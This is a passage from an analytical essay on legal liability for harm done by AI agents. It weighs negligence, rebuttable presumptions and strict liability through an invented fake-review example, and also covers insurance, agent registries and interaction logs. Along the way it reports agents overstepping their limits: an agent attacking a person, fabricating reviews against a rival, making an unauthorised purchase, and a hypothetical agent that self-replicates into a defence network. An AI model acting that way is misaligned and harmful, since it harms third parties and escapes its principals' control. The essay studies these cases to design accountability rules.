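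Some principals could escape liability under this rule but not under the presumption. The MJ Rathbun agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh did nothing to fix bugs in scientific software, so its operator could argue that the attack served none of their purposes. Under a presumption, the operator would have to explain why they had told the agent to respond to comments without asking.

### An illustrative calculation

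A simple model shows how these rules might affect a principal who will break the law if it pays. All the numbers are invented. A wrong gains her G. Somebody detects it with probability q, a court then attributes it to her with probability r, and attribution costs her S in compensation, penalties and lost business. The wrong pays when:

G > q × r × S

Suppose the reviews earn the owner $20,000, the chance of detection is 0.5 and attribution would cost her $100,000. If she ordered the reviews explicitly, r might be 0.9. Her expected cost would be 0.5 × 0.9 × $100,000, or $45,000, so she would expect to lose money. If she gave the AI agent only a vague goal, r might be 0.2. Her expected cost would then be $10,000, half of what the reviews earn her.

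The AI agent might not cheat when given a vague goal, but this doesn't change the comparison. If it cheats with probability p, the principal's expected gain and expected cost shrink by the same factor.

With these figures, the wrong is no longer profitable once r rises above 0.4. The next table gives guesses at r for a vague goal under each rule. Even under the rule about instructions, the principal runs some risk, because the rival might find a deleted order or persuade a court that the goal amounted to an order.

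| Rule | r for a vague goal | Expected cost | Does the wrong pay? | It pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for instructions | 0.2 | $10,000 | Yes | 100% |
| Negligence | 0.35 | $17,500 | Yes, narrowly | about 57% |
| Rebuttable presumption | 0.7 | $35,000 | No | about 29% |
| Strict liability | 0.9 | $45,000 | No | about 22% |

The result for negligence is fragile because r would exceed 0.4 if courts found carelessness a little more readily. The results for the presumption and strict liability are less fragile. Under either, staying vague no longer saves the owner enough to make fraud worthwhile.

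The same reasoning applies to precautions. Lawfare notes that a company may forgo a safety investment that costs more than the liability claims it expects, although ethics and reputation also matter. The incentive is worse for a principal who profits from the wrong. When r is 0.2, each wrong she prevents leaves her $10,000 poorer on average, so she would refuse even a free precaution. When r is 0.9, each wrong she prevents saves her $25,000, so a confirmation step that cut the risk of false reviews from 10% to 5% would be worth up to $1,250 to her.

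No attribution rule works well if wrongs are rarely detected. If the probability of detection, q, fell to 0.2, even a principal who explicitly ordered the fraud would expect to lose only $18,000, and the fraud would be profitable. The penalty, S, would have to rise above about $111,000 to deter it. This is a serious limit because fake reviews may be hard to tell from real ones. If illegal coordination is common, the FEC's failure to penalise coordinated advertisements is an extreme example of the same problem.

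### Principals who cannot pay

The owner can't lose money she doesn't have, so if she has only $30,000, the expected cost of an explicit order falls to $13,500, less than she gains. She could also deliberately limit how much she can lose. A forum post called *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating an AI system's acts as those of whoever deployed it. One commenter replied that individuals would create a limited liability company to run the AI. If the owner put $5,000 into such a company and a court could take nothing else, her expected cost under strict liability would be at most $2,250.

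*Capitalizing untethered AI agents* considers requiring some AI agents to hold a minimum amount of capital. It calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its acts to an accountable person or institution. An agent with an owner on record can still be untethered if that owner is a shell company with no money. In the model, deterring the fraud under strict liability would take a capital requirement of about $44,000, which is a lot for a small shop to set aside.

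Insurance may make liability easier to afford. Yao notes that insurers have started selling cover for AI liability, including a product for small businesses that Munich Re's subsidiary HSB announced in March 2026. Businesses with older policies may not know whether they are covered. According to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks comes from "silent" cover, in policies that neither include nor exclude AI.

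Insurance helps the rival get paid, but it can also make fraud cheap for the owner. If a policy left the owner to pay only the first $10,000, the expected cost of an explicit order would be $4,500. Insurers commonly exclude harm the customer intended, which preserves the deterrent but may leave the rival with nothing if the owner is broke. Holding the assistant firm liable as well would give the rival another source of compensation.

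Insurers could also encourage care by charging less for AI agents with good safeguards, as Yao suggests. The research institute LawAI doubts that insurers would choose the right safeguards, because their earlier attempts to reduce customers' cybersecurity risks were largely ineffective.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If businesses must insure against the same injuries, the public pays for the overlapping cover through higher prices. Strict liability is then worthwhile only if the added safety is worth more than the added cost. This objection is weaker for false reviews, since the rival is much less likely to be insured against a competitor's lies.

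Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect that the kinds of insurance available will influence how much liability seems reasonable. A legislature might therefore start with a presumption of fault that careful owners can rebut, and move to strict liability once small businesses can buy reliable insurance.

### Would stricter rules discourage useful AI agents?

The calculation covers only a principal who is willing to cheat. A higher r also exposes honest principals to liability, and some of them might stop using AI agents that would help them answer customers or keep accounts.

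Pearson (2026), in *Whodunit?*, would protect such users with a "negligence shield". A claimant would have to prove at least recklessness. The claimant could overcome the shield by proving any of three things:

- the user had technical expertise in AI
- the same model had previously committed a similar wrong under the user's supervision
- the user had deliberately chosen a model obviously designed to be dangerous

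Liability would move to the developer, or to the company that brought the model to market if that was a different company. Pearson argues that this company can prevent harm most cheaply, for example by training its users.

The shield would probably protect the owner in variants A and B, but not for further reviews after she had seen the first twenty. That seems fair to someone with no reason to expect fraud. The rival would still have a company to sue, so the proposal is better for victims than excusing the owner.

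But Pearson's argument relies heavily on people who barely understand chatbots or don't know they are using AI. The owner deliberately set an AI agent to work on her ranking. She doesn't need to know how a neural network operates to see that she should check what the agent publishes. The exception for expertise could also discourage learning, because an owner who took a course on AI might lose her protection.

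Ordinary negligence can have a similar effect on companies. A commenter on the forum post worried that companies might avoid producing evidence about their models' risks, since claimants could use it to show that a company knew of the danger when it deployed a model. Strict liability for compensation removes this reason to stay ignorant, because the company pays whether or not it tested the model.

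The best answer to the worry about over-deterrence is to limit strict liability to compensation and reserve penalties for owners who knew about the fraud. If an AI agent creates more value than harm, its users should usually be able to pay for the harm and still benefit.

Some policymakers may prefer to reward good safeguards directly. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses giving companies immunity in return for measures such as independent audits and public disclosures. But safeguards can fail. OpenAI designed its agent Operator to ask before making purchases, yet Haykel describes how it spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without authorisation. If immunity covered that kind of failure, the victim would bear the loss. A no-fault compensation scheme, which Haykel also considers, could compensate the victim, but someone would have to fund it and decide which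 harms it covered.

### Consumers who cannot supervise

Strict liability seems harsher when the principal is an ordinary consumer. Andrew, whose AI agent removed someone from a gym's waiting list, was trying to get into a class. He had no compliance staff and perhaps no practical way to review everything the agent did.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* gives three conditions for making manufacturers and deployers pay for harm regardless of fault. The business must be able to prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else and to respond to the threat of liability. Consumers must be hard to deter, for example because of cognitive biases. The remaining risk must be insurable. Logue thinks physical injuries meet these conditions but losses from financial advice don't, because a falling market, which the adviser can't control, can hurt many investors at once.

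Neither category includes false reviews. One shop's lost sales look more insurable than a market crash, and the firm that supplies the assistant can probably prevent fake accounts more cheaply than each of its customers can. But the owner is easier to deter than Logue's consumers, since she benefits from the ranking and can change the goal she set. There is a good case for making both pay, with the firm paying the larger share unless the owner encouraged the reviews. A legislature could require the claimant to prove negligence by someone like Andrew, but hold the company that supplied the agent strictly liable.

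That solution works less well for open-source software, where a consumer may have assembled the AI agent from free parts. The developers of those parts may have no contract with the consumer, may not have been paid, and may have no way to stop the agent. The consumer may then be the only person with any control over it, and a rebuttable presumption would at least let him show that he used it sensibly.

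### Harm that survives reasonable care

If the owner and the firm both took every precaution a reasonable person would expect and the AI agent still posted the reviews, the rival would bear the whole loss under a negligence rule. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (October 2026), the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questioned whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents harm third parties.

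Some advocates compare advanced AI with activities for which the law already imposes strict liability. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, likens developing the most advanced AI to blasting and handling toxic chemicals. It adds that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' labs.

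The comparison fits better for an AI agent that could disable a hospital's computers than for one that writes nasty reviews. Reasonable care doesn't eliminate every risk from driving either, yet the law generally requires proof of negligence after a crash. But drivers expose one another to similar risks, while a rival that doesn't use AI agents gets nothing in return for bearing the risk from the owner's agent. That is a good reason to make the owner and the firm pay for harm that serves her business, even if neither could have prevented it.

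Courts have relaxed the burden of proof before. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how US courts began to impose strict liability on manufacturers in the mid-twentieth century because injured customers struggled to prove negligence. Courts later moved the rules for poor designs and missing warnings back towards negligence, requiring claimants to show, for example, that a reasonable alternative design existed. A strict rule for AI agents could also move back towards negligence if courts started asking whether the owner should have configured the agent differently.

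### Linking an act to a principal

The estimates of r assume that the rival can find out whose AI agent posted the reviews. If investigators could trace the agent only one time in three, r under strict liability would fall from 0.9 to 0.3. The expected cost would fall to $15,000, making the fraud profitable again.

*How to Count AIs* uses the term "thin identity" for tying every action by an AI system to some human principal. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which that tie is missing. In 2030, a person lets an AI agent improve her home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' AI systems, and together they connect her to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection.

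Banks solve a similar problem by checking their customers' identities. But anyone who uses an AI agent has a reason to make it hard to trace, even if they plan no crime, because being linked to it could make them liable. Voluntary registration may therefore miss the people victims most need to find.

The paper proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would own. Each official act would carry a digital certificate. The AI system in charge could issue narrower permissions to subordinate agents, such as one allowing purchases of up to $100. The law would treat whatever an agent did under the company's identity as the company's own act, so the company couldn't avoid responsibility by saying a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority.

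This would establish whose agent posted the reviews, and nobody would have to examine the owner's wishes. But the paper favours limited liability for the company's owners, partly to encourage people to use the system. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also proposes a registry that offers limited liability as an incentive, but it would let courts hold the people behind the registered entity liable in some cases. Either scheme could raise r while lowering S, so it would need a capital or insurance requirement to deter a principal with little invested. AI Frontiers reports that the infrastructure to identify and track AI agents still doesn't exist.

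### What the logs can prove

Identifying the owner doesn't show what she asked for, tolerated or prohibited. To establish this, Yao relies mainly on interaction logs, which are time-stamped records of prompts, approvals, permissions and the AI agent's actions. In the review case, a useful log would also record what the agent had stored in memory and which messages it had opened. It could show that the agent read the complaints at 9:02, chose the rival at 9:03 and never asked the owner for approval.

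The rival has none of these records. The firm that runs the AI agent probably has most of them, the marketplace has details of the accounts, and the owner has her mailbox. If several companies supplied parts of the agent, each may have only some of the records. Yao recognises that the firm has a conflict of interest, since it may be liable if the log reveals a poor safeguard. If the firm's records are missing or selective, Yao would let a court infer that the absent records would have hurt the firm's case, or require the firm to disprove the rival's claim.

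That is a sensible way to share the burden of proof. The owner shouldn't lose because the firm deleted records she never controlled, but she should have to explain any she deleted herself. Yao also wants tamper-evident storage, which would make later changes visible but wouldn't prevent an AI agent from recording a false explanation.

Even a complete and accurate log can't prove what the owner wished. If the AI agent wrote "she will be pleased", that records only its inference, which may be wrong. Nobody can tell from the log whether she was in a passing bad mood or had a lasting desire to ruin the rival, and the log won't contain anything she told her sister in person. A recorded click on "approve" doesn't prove that she read what she was approving. These limits are a reason to base the presumption on her control of the agent and her response to its acts, and to use the messages as supporting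 evidence.

Keeping the messages also puts people's privacy at risk. A log detailed enough to explain variant B would contain private messages from the owner's sister, who never agreed to a marketing firm storing them. It might also contain customers' addresses and complaints, and a thief or an opposing lawyer could learn far more from it than who posted the reviews.

The firm could reduce this risk by recording the time the AI agent opened each message and a digital fingerprint of its contents, but not the text. A court could then order the owner to produce only the messages the agent read before it chose the rival, and use the fingerprints to check that she hadn't altered them. If she had deleted one, the fingerprint would show that it had existed but not what it said.
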